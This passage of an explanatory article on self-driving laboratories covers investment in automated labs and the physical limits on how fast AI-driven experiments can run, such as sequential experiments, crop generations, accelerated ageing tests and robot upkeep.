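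Investors and governments are nevertheless spending heavily. *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* (Evans and Desai, 2026) reports that two start-ups in the field, Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, raised $300 million and $235 million. Evans and Desai are investors looking for companies to back. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that the US Department of Energy has awarded $320 million for a platform that will include autonomous laboratories and offered another $294 million for research projects.

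The Genesis Mission, a US government programme, aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the American Institute of Physics. That would take growth of about 7 percent a year. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) advises applicants to be more ambitious and ask what ten-year problem they could solve in two years with large teams, unlimited AI and robotic experiments at national scale. Both goals concern scientific discovery, and laboratories could meet them without making any general AI model more capable.

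Mint's *With an eye on America, China is beefing up its AI-controlled labs* describes an automated laboratory in Shenzhen, owned by the drug-discovery company XtalPi, where hundreds of robot arms test hypotheses from an AI model day and night. According to the article, such laboratories are unlikely to produce big scientific breakthroughs for now and are likely to help manufacturing more.

### Waiting for crops and cells

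Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that more money and better software can't make every experiment go faster. Cells and animals develop at their own speed, he wrote, and experiments with materials and hardware also take time. Many experiments must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. A project may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

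Amodei, whose company sells AI systems, still predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, about ten times the normal speed. He thought physical and human delays would prevent a much larger speed-up. His forecast is about discovery, and it starts from the arrival of AI more capable than any that existed in 2024.

If a project needs k experiments that must follow one another, and each takes time t, the minimum duration is

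T = k × t.

Parallel experiments help when they reduce k. Suppose each reaction in the earlier 16-bottle example takes a day. Testing one bottle at a time could take 15 days, while running four reactions side by side would identify the contaminated bottle in one day. Laboratories can also share the work. *LAP* describes a project in which software coordinated laboratories in five places, from Toronto to Fukuoka. They made and measured more than 1,000 candidate materials for organic lasers and found 21 that performed especially well.

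Software can also help by choosing better experiments. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (2026) reviews evidence on the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a goal divided by the number the software needs. IntuitionLabs' *Self-Driving Labs in Pharma* (2026) cites a preprint that found a median factor of 6, but warns that it had not been peer-reviewed. If the reference method picks experiments at random, the saving over a skilled scientist would be smaller. In Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024), the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani described an automated laboratory that learned more about catalytic reactions in five days than researchers typically do in six months.

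Much of the time research takes also doesn't depend on how fast natural processes run. GPT-5's six rounds of protein experiments at Ginkgo took six months, but most plates needed only about 20 hours to react. If all the plates in each round had run at once, the reactions for all six rounds would have taken about five days. Preparation, analysis, repairs and deliveries presumably took up much of the rest, and better automation could shorten all of these.

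Crop experiments are harder to speed up. Suppose a wheat breeder needs six generations of plants and grows two a year. Planting a thousand fields would let the breeder compare more plants in each generation, but the work would still take three years, because each generation grows from the seeds of the last. Breeders can reduce t by growing wheat under lamps for about 22 hours a day, which gives up to six generations a year and could shorten the wait to one year. Amodei expected AI to find more such workarounds over time, for example by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells.

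A faster substitute may not give the same answer as the slow experiment. Many chemical reactions run roughly twice as fast for every 10 degrees Celsius of extra heat. At that rate, a coating kept 40 degrees hotter than usual would age about 16 times as fast (2⁴), and a ten-year durability test would take about seven and a half months. But the result is reliable only if the coating fails in the same way at both temperatures, and the surest way to check that is to run the full ten-year test at the usual temperature.

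### Building and repairing the machines

Factories also have to build the robots and instruments, and crews have to install and maintain them. Electricity is probably a minor problem. If a humanoid uses about 500 watts, a fleet of 10,000 working 10 hours a day would draw about 2 megawatts on average, not counting the computers that train its models. Repairs and supervision would take more effort. If the fleet's robots called for help as often as the library robot did, responding would keep up to about 540 people busy.

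AI systems may be able to do some of this work. Bai and colleagues present a system that starts from a scientific goal and either the available equipment or an empty room. It designs the layout, builds a virtual copy of the laboratory, and develops the robots' skills and the experimental procedure. They tested it on a real experiment that made quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. If such systems become reliable, setting up a new experiment could take much less engineering, but factories would still have to make the robots and instruments.
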